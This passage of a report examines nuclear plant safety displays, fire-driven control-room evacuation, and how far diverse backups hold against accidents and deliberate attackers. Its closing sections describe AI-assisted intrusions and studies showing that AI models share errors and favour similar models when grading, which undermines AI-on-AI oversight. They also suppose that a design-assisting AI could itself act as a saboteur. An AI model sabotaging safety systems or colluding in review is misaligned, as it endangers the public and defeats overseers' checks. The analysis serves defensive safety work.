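| E | Tracking radioactive releases | Radioactive gas leaving the plant |

A relief valve's position is a type D variable. The Three Mile Island crew trusted a reading about one valve when broader readings suggested that the reactor was losing coolant. This is a good reason to monitor safety functions as well as equipment.

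Older and newer plants follow different versions of the guide. The NRC's *Guidance on Application of Regulatory Guide 1.97* (2015), a draft for its reviewers, explains that plants licensed before June 2006 committed to earlier revisions with a fixed list of variables. Later revisions let designers select the variables using general criteria. The earlier revisions also sort instruments into three quality categories. For Category 1, the strictest, no single failure may deprive operators of the information they need to judge the plant's safety and keep it safe.

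The same guidance lets many older boiling water reactors use neutron instruments that do not meet Category 1 criteria, but the plant should check that its power distribution will keep those instruments running during design-basis events. This condition matters because the Forsmark crew relied on their neutron readings when rod position readings were missing.

A single-failure rule alone does not protect redundant displays that run the same software. That is why point 4 of the NRC's policy on digital systems calls for independent displays as well as manual controls. It does not prescribe a list of readings, but a reasonable minimum for a pressurized water reactor might look like this:

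| Critical safety function | Main reading | Possible cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the chain reaction | Neutron level | Control rod positions |
| Removing heat from the core | Temperature where coolant leaves the core | Steam generator level and feedwater flow |
| Keeping enough coolant | Water level in the reactor | Coolant temperature and pressure |
| Isolating the containment | Positions of the isolation valves | Flow or radiation in the pipes outside |
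| Keeping the containment intact | Containment pressure | Containment temperature |

### Following one reading from sensor to meter

A separate meter on the control panel can still depend on the main system. A typical hardwired pressure reading reaches it in five steps.

1. A narrow pipe carries the plant's pressure to a sensor.
2. A transmitter converts the pressure into an electric current. Many use a range of 4 to 20 milliamps, so that 4 means the bottom of the scale, 12 the middle and 20 the top.
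3. A power supply drives this current around the circuit.
4. A signal splitter sends one copy of the reading to the protection computers and another toward the meter. An isolator keeps a fault on one branch from disturbing the other.
5. The current moves the meter's needle, with no software involved.

Starting the scale at 4 milliamps helps operators recognize a dead instrument. If the wire breaks, the current drops to zero and the needle falls below the bottom of the scale, where no real pressure would put it. A fault that leaves a plausible current flowing is harder to notice.

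Four parts of this path could be common to the meter and the main system:

| Shared part | Example of a fault | What operators would see |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dirt blocks its pipe | The same wrong pressure on the meter and screens |
| Signal splitter | Its input circuit sticks at one value | The same steady but outdated pressure on both |
| Power supply | Its voltage disappears | Both readings lost together |
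| Calibration tool | A test gauge reads 5 percent high | Similar errors on every instrument that technicians set with it |

Adding more sensors does not reveal the calibration fault. Operators normally gain confidence when several channels agree, but here the channels agree because technicians gave them all the same error. Using a second test gauge, or having different people calibrate the backup, would reduce the risk.

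Designs differ in how much equipment the backup shares with the main system. The AP1000's backup has its own sensors, while the British EPR's shares the equipment that converts sensor signals. Connecting a meter to the signal before it enters any digital equipment protects the meter against software faults, but a fault in a shared sensor would still affect both the meter and the screens.

Complete separation also has a drawback, because a seldom-used emergency meter might be unfamiliar, or broken without anyone knowing. The NRC's draft guidance recommends using the same instruments for accidents as for normal operation where practicable. Crews know those instruments well and are more likely to notice when one drifts. As a compromise, the guidance allows operators to read a variable on the same display in both situations, with signals from different sensors. This preserves familiarity, but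 a display failure could then affect both uses. Another option is to keep the independent meter in daily use beside the main screen, so that operators regularly compare the two.

### When part of a system starts and the screen reports success

The NRC warns that a partial start of a safety system can be worse than none if the displays show a complete start. If nothing starts, the flow meters read zero and the crew follows its procedures to the manual controls. After a partial start, a pump is running and some water is flowing, which seems to confirm the false display.

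Suppose a reactor is losing 300 cubic meters of water an hour through a leak. Two emergency pumps should each inject 200 cubic meters an hour, together enough to raise the reactor's water level. The screen shows both pumps running, but only one is, so the reactor is losing a net 100 cubic meters an hour.

The crew can check the reported flow against the tank that supplies the pumps. If the tank has a floor area of 100 square meters, its level should fall in ten minutes by

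400 × (10 ÷ 60) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.67 meters

With one pump running, the tank level falls by only 0.33 meters. The difference shows that something is wrong, but by then the reactor has lost about 17 cubic meters more water than it has gained. The check also does not identify the faulty reading, because the tank gauge could be wrong or water could be entering the tank from elsewhere. A third measurement, such as the current drawn by each pump's motor, would help operators find the cause.

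The NRC expects operators to detect most false actuations because instruments on the affected equipment normally show them. This is reasonable if those instruments are independent of the fault, but much less so if one software error both starts the wrong equipment and produces the wrong display. The agency therefore asks reviewers to consider false indications together with partial and total failures.

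### Checking readings against physics

Operators can also check temperature against pressure, because water's boiling point depends on its pressure. Water boils at about 345°C at 155 bar, roughly the normal pressure in a pressurized water reactor, and at about 286°C at 70 bar.

Suppose the pressure gauge has fallen to 70 bar and the coolant thermometer reads 300°C. Water normally boils under those conditions, so either steam has replaced the water around the thermometer or one of the instruments is wrong. The crew should treat the core as short of water until they know which. At Three Mile Island, operators could have detected the boiling by comparing temperature with pressure, even though the pressurizer level helped to hide it.

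Some cross-checks look good in principle but need instruments that do not work well enough. Early versions of Regulatory Guide 1.97 listed core temperature in boiling water reactors as an independent check on water level. The NRC later dropped the requirement pending further development of the thermometers.

Physical checks work best against accidental faults, which seldom produce a set of wrong readings that fit together. Someone falsifying readings deliberately could try to make them consistent. The checks also use up time that operators may need for manual action. The first full round at Forsmark took 20 minutes, which was acceptable because two divisions were already cooling the core. In an accident that left only ten minutes to act, operators would need a few trustworthy readings that they could compare at a glance.

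## What if the control room itself cannot be used?

Operators can shut a reactor down and keep it cool from panels elsewhere in the plant if they first disconnect the control room's wiring. Independent switches and meters in the control room are useless if smoke drives the crew out, and of little use if a fire burns the cables connecting them to the pumps and valves. A fire burned such cables at Browns Ferry in 1975, and most US rules on the subject date from that fire.

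### The Browns Ferry fire

On March 22, 1975, workers were sealing a hole around cables in the wall between the Unit 1 reactor building and the cable spreading room, where the cables from the control room fan out. They held a candle near a temporary foam seal to check for air leaks, and the foam caught fire. NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975) explains that air pressure was slightly higher on the workers' side, so a draft carried the flames through the wall. The workers fought the fire on their side, apparently without realizing it was spreading on the other.

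The fire burned for about seven and a half hours and did most of its damage in an area of roughly 40 by 20 feet. NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976) counts 1,611 cables there as damaged or presumed damaged. Of these, 628 were safety-related, according to *40th Anniversary of Browns Ferry fire signals US reactors still vulnerable* (2015) by Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. Hardly anything besides the cables burned. As their insulation burned away, bare wires touched each other and their metal trays, and many pumps and valves lost their control power.

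According to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's. Smoke entered the control room, but the crew stayed and shut Unit 1 down by hand. They opened relief valves to lower the reactor's pressure until the condensate booster pumps, which normally supply the feedwater pumps, could push water in. The control rod drive pumps added a smaller flow. The water level, normally about 200 inches above the fuel, fell to 48 inches above it before recovering.

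The NRC correctly concluded that adequate cooling was always available. At Unit 1, however, the emergency systems had failed, and cooling depended on operators working out how to use ordinary plant equipment.

The fire also lasted longer than necessary because people were reluctant to spray water on electrical cables. Water eventually put the fire out, and NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) reports that using water early would have significantly reduced the damage and the difficulty of shutting down.

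### What the rules require

General Design Criterion 19, which the NRC's predecessor adopted in 1971, already covered leaving the control room. It requires equipment outside the room for "prompt hot shutdown of the reactor", including the instruments and controls to keep the reactor in that state. In hot shutdown the chain reaction has stopped, but the water is still hot and under pressure. The equipment must also make it possible, with suitable procedures, to reach cold shutdown later, when the water is below its normal boiling point and a leak is therefore much less dangerous.

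Criterion 19 does not describe what a fire might do to the wiring. After Browns Ferry, a review group made more than 50 recommendations, according to NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Special Projects*. The resulting regulation, 10 CFR 50.48, and its detailed Appendix R took effect in February 1981, as NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) records. Appendix R covers plants that were operating before 1979, and newer plants have similar conditions in their licenses. The current text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, limits the damage that a single fire may do:

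| Equipment needed for | What one fire may damage |
|---|---|
| Hot shutdown | One train must remain undamaged |
| Cold shutdown | Both trains, if workers can repair one within 72 hours |
| Limiting a design-basis accident | Both trains |

The last row looks surprisingly lenient. The rationale for the rule is that losing equipment meant for accidents after a fire does not by itself endanger the public. That is reasonable if no accident is under way, but a fire can itself cause a leak by falsely opening a relief valve.

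Plants can protect redundant cables with fire barriers or, as Nuclear Engineering International describes, with at least 20 feet of clear space. If a plant relies on distance, the rule also requires fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment. But cables from every division come together in the control room, and often in the spreading room too, so neither method may be practical there. The plant then needs a way to shut down that doesn't depend on anything in the room.

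Since 2004, plants have been able to choose a risk-informed alternative based on NFPA 805, a National Fire Protection Association standard. Instead of meeting every separation rule, the plant models possible fires and calculates how much each departure from the rules adds to the risk of core damage. This directs money toward the most dangerous rooms, but the result depends on what the model includes. Sandia National Laboratories' 2001 report *Risk Methods Insights Gained From Fire Incidents* reviewed 25 plant fires and found that fire risk models typically left out the spread of smoke and the possibility of several fires starting at once. The models also left out some improvised actions that had worked in real fires, so they could overstate risk as well as understate it.

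### Leaving an intact room, or losing its circuits

If toxic gas forces the crew out of the control room, the room's equipment still works and automatic systems continue to protect the plant. But the operators need a remote shutdown station, a second set of controls and displays from which they can take over.

A serious fire in the control room calls for alternate shutdown, because the room's circuits may be dead or sending false commands. The controls outside must work whatever happens to the wiring inside. Many plants use the same panel for fires and for evacuations that leave the wiring intact, such as after a gas leak. A panel that is adequate after a gas leak could fail after a fire if its circuits run through the control room.

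Alternate shutdown equipment does not have to meet the single-failure criterion, so a plant may rely on one train. If an unrelated fault disabled that train after a fire, the crew would have to improvise.

### How a transfer switch hands over command

A transfer switch changes which control station a piece of equipment obeys. For an emergency pump, the handover might work like this:

1. In normal operation, wires run from the pump's circuit breaker to a switch in the control room and back. Turning that switch sends current to a coil that closes the breaker and starts the pump.
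2. After leaving the control room, an operator turns the transfer switch, which is outside the area that the fire can reach.
3. Some of its contacts open the wires to the control room. Neither a person nor a damaged cable there can now operate the pump.
4. Other contacts connect a control switch on the local panel, with its own fuse.
5. The operator starts the pump from the panel.

The transfer switch must disconnect the control room wiring as well as connect the local switch, because a damaged cable left in the circuit could still start or stop the pump. For many components, the transfer also disconnects the automatic start signals, so the crew has to notice and respond to changes that the protection system would normally handle. Anyone at the panel could take control of equipment away from the control room, so plants restrict access to the panel and often have an alarm that sounds in the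 control room when someone turns a transfer switch.

### Why isolation has to come early

A burning cable can start equipment as well as disable it. If a live wire touches the wire leading to a pump's start coil, current flows as if an operator had turned the switch, which engineers call a hot short. Hot shorts are a particular problem for equipment that needs current to act, since an ordinary broken wire would leave such equipment off.

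These faults caused serious problems during a 1982 fire at the Armenian nuclear plant. According to Sandia National Laboratories, a main feedwater pump started without its lubricating oil pumps. Operators could not stop it from the control room, so electricians cut its power at a local supply board. Other faults connected the generators to the grid, where they ran as motors and one of them caught fire. A diesel generator also lost its connection to the emergency equipment it was meant to power.

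Unit 1 had no active core cooling for a time, but natural circulation carried heat to its large steam generators. More than five hours after the fire began, workers restored active cooling by running a temporary cable from the diesel generator building to an emergency pump. Armenia and Browns Ferry were the only fires in the review with clear evidence of several false actuations. They may not be typical, since Sandia chose fires for their severity or for what could be learned from them.

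Transferring control can stop further false commands, but it can't undo earlier damage. In 1985 the NRC warned of a problem that inspectors had found at Wolf Creek in Kansas. If a fire damaged certain circuits before operators turned the transfer switches, it could blow fuses that the local controls also needed. Operators would then have to find and replace the fuses before starting the equipment. A separate fuse for the local circuit avoids this.

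A 1992 NRC notice described a fault that is harder to repair. A hot short could bypass the switches that stop a valve's motor at the end of its travel, so the motor would keep pushing until it damaged the valve. Operators might then be unable to move the valve even from a working local panel.

These faults are a strong reason to isolate the circuits early, but leaving the control room too soon also has drawbacks. The control room has far more displays than the backup panel, and staying there helped the crews at both Browns Ferry and Armenia. Procedures therefore need to give clear conditions for leaving, so that the shift supervisor doesn't have to weigh these risks while the room fills with smoke.

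### From hot shutdown to cold shutdown

The panel needs only enough equipment for a controlled shutdown. In a pressurized water reactor, it typically has these controls and readings, though some controls may be elsewhere in the plant:

| Purpose | Controls | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the chain reaction stopped | Pumps that add borated water | Neutron level |
| Removing heat | Auxiliary feedwater and steam release valves | Steam generator level and pressure, coolant temperature |
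| Keeping enough coolant | Charging pumps and letdown valves | Pressurizer level and pressure |

The panel may omit a reading if operators can infer it from another. For example, the NRC has accepted steam generator level as adequate confirmation that auxiliary feedwater is flowing.

The exact sequence varies between plants, but a shutdown after a control room fire generally begins with the crew tripping the reactor before they leave. If they can't, someone can open the trip breakers or cut the rod drives' power at the switchgear. Operators then go to their assigned places and isolate the control room's circuits, giving priority to those for valves that could drain the reactor if they opened spuriously. If the grid supply has failed, they start a diesel generator locally.

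Next, the operators feed the steam generators and release steam to carry away decay heat, while the charging pumps replace lost coolant. This holds the plant in hot shutdown. They then add boron, because colder water strengthens the chain reaction, and release more steam to cool the plant further. At about 350°F (177°C) and a much lower pressure, they can connect the residual heat removal system, which cools the water to below about 200°F (93°C). Under Appendix R, a plant that relies on alternate shutdown must be able to reach that temperature within 72 hours, even without power from the grid.

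### What makes a manual action credible after a fire

Some of this work takes place at individual valves and breakers, perhaps on a route near the fire. Besides a timed demonstration, the NRC's 2007 guidance on manual actions during fires, NUREG-1852, sets practical conditions:

- Heat, smoke, radiation, noise and darkness must not prevent people from reaching the equipment and using it.
- The equipment must still work, as must the instruments that show when to act and whether the action succeeded.
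- Operators need working communications, protective gear and any keys, ladders or tools for the job.
- There must be enough trained people, with written procedures, who are not also needed to fight the fire.

Even when these conditions are met, a plant needs NRC approval before it can rely on operators to work around fire damage instead of separating redundant equipment as Appendix R requires. Many plants had come to rely on such actions without that approval. In 2005 the NRC proposed a rule allowing them under set conditions, but it withdrew the proposal the next year, and plants had to fix their fire protection or apply for exemptions.

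Even Browns Ferry, where the fire had happened, took a long time to comply. *NRC Makes Final Decision On Browns Ferry And St. Lucie Violations* (Dalton, 2010) reports two fire protection findings at the plant, one of which the NRC rated as having substantial safety significance.

### Narora: no control room and no power

On March 31, 1993, a fire at Narora 1, a 220-megawatt heavy-water reactor in northern India, blacked out the unit for about 17 hours, and smoke forced the crew out of the control room. Broken turbine blades had caused violent vibration, hydrogen had escaped from the generator and ignited, and burning oil had spread the fire to cables. Operators tripped the reactor by hand within a minute, before the blackout and evacuation.

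Workers started diesel-driven fire pumps to send water to the steam generators, which received heat from the core by natural circulation. Others climbed through the dark building with flashlights and opened valves by hand to let a boron solution flow into the reactor and make sure it stayed shut down.

Of the 25 fires in the Sandia review, the one at Narora was the only one that forced a crew to abandon the main control room, and arguably the most serious threat to nuclear safety. None of the 25 damaged a reactor core. The Narora crew depended on pumps with their own engines, hand-operated valves, and water that circulated by itself. A transfer switch alone would not have been enough, because it changes where a pump is controlled from but does not supply the pump with power.

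### When the backup panel is another computer

Newer designs often replace the remote panel of switches and meters with a digital workstation. The AP1000's, for example, is similar to the operator workstations in its control room. Familiar displays make mistakes less likely during an evacuation, and the crew can see much more than on an old panel. Fiber-optic links also reduce the risk from hot shorts, because a burned fiber stops carrying messages and is very unlikely to produce a valid start command.

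But if both workstations run on the same platform, one software defect could disable both. Digital systems may also share networks and controllers, according to the NRC's guidance on digital failures. The handover also depends on software if the transfer switch only signals the controllers to accept commands from one workstation or the other.

| Problem | Hardwired controls in the control room | Digital workstation elsewhere, same platform | Hardwired panel elsewhere |
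|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke forces the crew out | Out of reach | Works | Works |
| Fire damages control room circuits | May fail | Works if isolated | Works if isolated |
| Shared software fails | Works | May fail | Works |

A plant with hardwired controls in the control room and a digital workstation elsewhere can handle either a control room fire or a software failure, but could lose both sets of controls if the two coincided. That is very unlikely if the events are independent, but less so if fire damage produces unusual inputs that trigger a software defect. A few hardwired controls at the remote location would cover this case, but they would require more cables and testing.

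GE Vernova's safety case for a small reactor in Britain includes a main and a secondary control room. The second room may not be a sufficient backup, because its independence from the first will depend on what equipment they share. In the United States, the NRC's July 2026 proposal on departures from the general design criteria would also cover Criterion 19.

### How often plants test the transfer

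Standard US operating rules call for checking the remote instruments every 31 days and testing each required control circuit and transfer switch every 18 months. Some plants now set their own intervals under an NRC-approved program. If a required function stops working, the plant must normally restore it within 30 days or shut down. During startup testing at a new plant, a crew also trips the reactor from outside the control room and keeps it stable.

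An 18-month interval leaves time for faults to go unnoticed. Suppose each transfer switch develops a hidden fault on average once in 100 years. A fault would go undetected for nine months on average, so at any moment the chance that a given switch is faulty is about

0.01 × 0.75 = 0.75 percent

If a shutdown needed 20 such switches, the chance that at least one was faulty would be

1 − 0.9925²⁰ ≈ 14 percent

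These numbers are illustrative, and operators could often get around one faulty switch by operating the breaker or valve directly. But they would first have to discover the fault, during an evacuation and with few instruments.

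## Do diverse backups hold against a deliberate attacker?

A diverse backup makes a deliberate attack harder, but it may help much less than it does against accidents, because someone who has defeated the main system may be able to defeat the backup too. The remaining protection depends largely on what the two systems share outside their circuits, such as suppliers, maintenance tools and staff.

### How a gain of 100 becomes a gain of two

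The chance of losing both systems is

P(both fail) = P(main fails) × P(backup fails | main fails)

The last term is the chance that the backup fails given that the main system has failed. For accidental faults it might be 1 in 100, as in the earlier example of a diverse backup, and total failure would then be 100 times rarer than it would be without a backup.

An attacker can target both systems, which raises this last term. In an adversarial common-cause failure, someone or something deliberately defeats several safeguards at once. The beta factor does not cover such failures because analysts estimate it from records of accidental ones.

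Suppose an attacker has defeated a plant's main protection system and wants to defeat the backup. The same maintenance tools give him a 25 percent chance of doing so, a shared supplier 15 percent, and staff who work on both systems 20 percent. The backup also has a 1 percent chance of failing by itself. If these chances are independent, the backup fails with a probability of

1 − 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 0.5

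The backup then only halves the chance of total failure. The numbers are illustrative, but they also show what happens as the plant closes the shared routes one by one.

| What the two systems still share | Chance that the backup fails too | Gain from the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, supplier and staff | 50% | 2 times |
| Supplier and staff | 33% | 3 times |
| Staff | 21% | 5 times |
| None of these | 1% | 100 times |

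Most of the benefit of a diverse backup against a deliberate attacker comes from removing the last route by which one person could disable both systems. A plant that buys its backup from a different company and services it with different tools could still gain little if one technician can disable both.

An attacker who knows the testing schedule can also wait until the backup is out of service. If testing takes up 1 percent of the time, an accident has only a 1 percent chance of happening during a test. The attacker may also be able to cause the disturbance that the plant needs protection from. The earlier risk calculation used a rate of one such disturbance every ten years, so the yearly risk was a tenth of the chance that protection fails. That tenfold reduction disappears if the attacker both causes the disturbance and blocks the response to it.

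### Davis-Besse, Natanz and a petrochemical plant

On January 25, 2003, the Slammer computer worm reached the network of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. NRC's *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003) reports that operators lost a display of the plant's main safety readings for 4 hours and 50 minutes and the plant process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The control and protection functions kept working. An analog backup for the safety display also kept working, according to HITBSecNews' *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003). The reactor had been shut down since February 2002, as CBS News reported, so the operators had little need for the displays that day.

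The worm spread to random addresses, so it was not aimed at Davis-Besse. It came in through a consultant's data line that bypassed the company's firewall, which would have blocked it. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. The NRC had also warned plants about such connections in a 2002 security order, but the company's IT staff dealt with the order without telling the plant's engineers what they had done.

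Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, targeted centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It damaged them by changing their speed while it showed operators readings recorded during normal operation. An earlier version interfered with the equipment that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. The control network had no direct internet connection, so someone probably carried the worm in on a portable drive. Outside estimates put the losses at about 1,000 centrifuges, a minority of those at the site. The false readings could not hide that centrifuges were breaking, but they made it much harder to work out why.

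Comparing readings would help operators less against an attacker who replays recorded readings from a healthy plant than against accidental faults, because the recorded readings agree with one another. An independent meter helps only if the attacker cannot also change what it shows.

In 2017, attackers broke into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut down an industrial process when it becomes dangerous, much as a protection system trips a reactor. Each one had three processors that ran the same program and voted on the result. When the attackers tried to install their own code, a check between the processors failed, and the controllers safely shut down part of the plant. Nobody was hurt, and the owner found the intrusion while investigating the shutdown.

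The three processors gave little protection against someone who could reprogram all of them, although comparing them exposed a mistake in the attackers' code. More careful attackers might have avoided that mistake. The controllers also had a physical key switch that can block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allows it.

These cases support fail-safe design and independent displays, but they are weaker evidence about diverse backups, because none of the attackers is known to have tried to defeat both the main system and a hardwired backup.

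### What hardwired circuits keep out

A hardwired backup has no software or network connection, so it blocks the kinds of remote attack that are easiest to repeat at many plants, but other attacks can get around it.

| Attack | Does a hardwired backup resist it? |
|---|---|
| Sending false commands over a network | Yes, unless they enter downstream of the backup |
| Installing malicious code | Yes |
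| Disconnecting wires or jamming a breaker | No |
| Changing the trip limit in the design documents | No |
| Tampering with the tool that calibrates the sensors | No |
| Showing operators false readings | Only if they have independent displays and trust them |

The NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) treats analog equipment and passive features as ways to avoid cyber risk altogether, but only if the plant does not rely on digital equipment to develop or maintain them. It gives the example of a digital calibration system that someone corrupts before it reaches the plant, which technicians would then unknowingly use to miscalibrate the analog equipment.

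Suppose such a tool makes every pressure instrument read 5 percent low. A trip that should happen at 160 bar would happen only when the real pressure reached

160 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 168 bar

If technicians had used the tool on the main system and the backup, both would trip late, and their readings would still agree.

Deceiving the operators takes even less access, since a crew that sees normal readings has no reason to use a manual switch. An attacker could also convince the crew that they face a different accident, leading them to make the real one worse using controls that work, as the Three Mile Island crew did without anyone trying to mislead them.

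De-energize-to-trip circuits are a strong defense against crude attacks, because an attacker who destroys the computers or cuts their power will usually trip the reactor. If someone compromises a support system and the safety equipment responds by going to its safe state, the NRC does not count that as an adverse impact, provided it does not lead to radiological sabotage. This makes sense for radiation safety, but it does less to protect people who depend on the electricity, since the same attack could shut down several plants at once.

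### Two reviews that rarely meet

The NRC reviews diversity and cybersecurity separately. In its guidance on digital protection systems, "common-cause failure" always means a failure caused by a latent design defect. The diversity review therefore examines whether a single design mistake could disable both the main system and the backup, but not whether an attacker could deliberately disable both. If an application describes cybersecurity features, NRC staff check only that these features do not make the safety system less reliable or less able to perform its safety function.

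The diversity analysis also considers separately some events that an attacker could combine. It treats a spurious actuation as the start of an accident, separate from a failure to act. An attacker might use false commands to cause a leak and also block the emergency injection needed to respond to it.

Cybersecurity falls under a different regulation, 10 CFR 73.54, which dates from 2009. eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* requires a plant to provide "high assurance" that it protects its digital systems against cyberattacks, up to the design basis threat, which is the NRC's definition of the attackers that a plant must be able to resist. The rule covers systems for safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with equipment that supports them.

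Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one way to comply. The NRC published the current revision on February 3, 2023, as Gavrilas told the commissioners in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*. A draft of the next revision appears in the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026).

Some separation makes sense because security measures can interfere with safety. A lock that keeps intruders away from a manual switch might also delay an operator. Installing a security fix in protection software changes a program that engineers have already tested, so safety reviewers are right to be careful about such changes. But the most important number here is the probability that one attack defeats both the main system and its backup, and neither the diversity guidance nor 10 CFR 73.54 calls for plants to estimate it.

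### An attempt to join them

The NRC's 2026 cybersecurity guide comes closer to treating safety and security as one problem. It supports a newer rule, 10 CFR 73.110, which eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* reproduces. Plants licensed under Part 53, a recent set of rules for all types of reactor, can choose it instead of 73.54. It asks for "reasonable assurance" instead of "high assurance", and it bases the required protection on how much harm an attack could do. The analysis has up to three levels:

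1. **The whole plant.** Analysts ask whether a cyberattack could cause a release above the dose limit, or disable the digital equipment that keeps intruders out, given the plant's design. If not, most of the cybersecurity requirements shrink considerably.
2. **Its functions.** If an attack could do serious harm, analysts look at how someone might reach the equipment, for example through a network or a portable device. The plant then tries to close those routes with measures that need no action by people or digital systems, such as a link that can only carry data outward.
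3. **Individual systems.** For any remaining routes, analysts work out the attack in detail and choose ways to prevent it, detect it and respond.

At the first two levels, the NRC tells analysts to assume that an attack succeeds once the attacker gains access. In the earlier formula, this sets the chance of failure to 1 for every digital function the attacker can reach. Independent and diverse backups can then reduce the risk, but only if the attacker cannot reach them through the same access. This is a much better test for deliberate attacks than a probability based on past accidents, because nobody has enough records of attacks on reactors to calculate a probability of attack.

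The guide also considers timing. If an attack can cause an accident directly, the plant may have little time to respond and needs strong protection. If the attacker has to disable something and then wait for an unrelated disturbance, staff may find the damage first, so detection is more valuable, which is another reason to test backups often.

However, the guide leaves out attacks that combine hacking with physical sabotage. Analysts do not have to consider someone tampering with analog equipment by hand or destroying it with explosives. Other NRC rules cover intruders and dishonest employees, and the guide calls for coordination with the program that deals with insiders. Even so, the analysis would not include an attack by an employee who corrupted the main system's software and disconnected the backup's wires.

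More plants may soon be able to use this approach. In June, the NRC proposed a rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), that covers cybersecurity among many other subjects. A draft guide issued with it, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (NRC, 2026), would open 73.110 to plants licensed under the older rules, including all the large reactors now running in the United States. The NRC had apparently not finalized the proposal by late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the same executive order.

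The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* that the proposal would treat attacks causing disasters worse than Three Mile Island as acceptable. The group objects to the security proposal as a whole and does not single out cybersecurity. Its objection still applies in part to the new approach, because a rule that measures attacks by the radiation dose outside the plant may require little protection against an attack that wrecks the reactor but keeps the dose below the limit.

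### What AI adds to the attacker's side

AI systems can already do much of the work in some computer intrusions. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, including chemical manufacturers. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, and a few of the attempts succeeded. The group was trying to steal information, so the case does not show that AI can take over industrial equipment.

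Britain's AI Security Institute has tested AI models on a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Models released up to February 2026 completed, on average, fewer than two of the attack's seven steps. Stronger models have come out since, so this result is a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

The shared routes in the first table matter more if AI makes attacks easier. It takes a lot of study to work out how a particular plant's two systems connect and to produce false readings that are consistent with each other. Plants have relied partly on few people having the time and expertise to do this. AI is likely to weaken that protection, but disconnecting a wire would still require a person or a machine at the plant.

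### Why two AI models are weak backups for each other

A plant that used an AI model in its controls might want a second model to check the first. The value of that check depends on the two models making different mistakes, and the evidence so far suggests they may not.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

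In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. They also had models grade one another's answers, and the graders favored models that resembled them. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. A checker with this bias would be most likely to approve the mistakes it would have made itself.

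More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which model was correct.

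Separately written programs also tend to fail together when AI writes them. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI coding agents instead of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. In a million test cases, two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 if they had failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

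Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times, about a threefold improvement. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed at all. But if the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have been expected to fail less than once:

3 × 0.000387² × 1,000,000 ≈ 0.45

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar shortfall. Voting gave less than half the improvement expected if failures were independent, and no group beat the best single model. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language, and changing the instructions made almost no difference.

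*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that buying models from two companies is weak evidence that the models are independent, because companies train on much of the same public text, sometimes build on the same earlier models, and test on the same benchmarks. The paper recommends measuring how often two models fail together, and repeating the measurement whenever either one changes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) explores one way to do this by comparing 38 models' repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts.

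These studies all measure accidental errors, mostly on quizzes and short programs, so they do not give a failure rate for AI in a control room. Deliberate attacks would probably make the problem worse, because an attacker could test many inputs in advance and keep the ones that mislead both models.

An AI model that helps design these systems could itself be the attacker, or just unreliable. This is a reason against having one model design both the main system and its backup, and against relying on a second copy of that model to review the work. The second copy could share whatever tendency led the first to do poor or harmful work.

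### The case for simple backups anyway

One objection is that this analysis is too pessimistic about hardwired backups. The gain of two depends on the assumption that the attacker has a good chance of reaching the backup through people, tools or suppliers. Most attackers work remotely and have none of these. Against them, a hardwired backup with no network connection could come close to the full gain of 100.

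The backup also makes an attack harder to repeat. One flaw in a widely used digital platform might expose every plant that runs it, but disabling hardwired switches at ten plants means getting someone into ten buildings. Suppose an attacker has found such a flaw and has a 20 percent chance of placing a helper at any one plant. He could defeat the main systems at all ten, but his chance of also defeating all ten backups would be

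0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million

if the attempts were independent. Each attempt also risks exposing the whole operation, since a helper can get caught in a way that a piece of software cannot.

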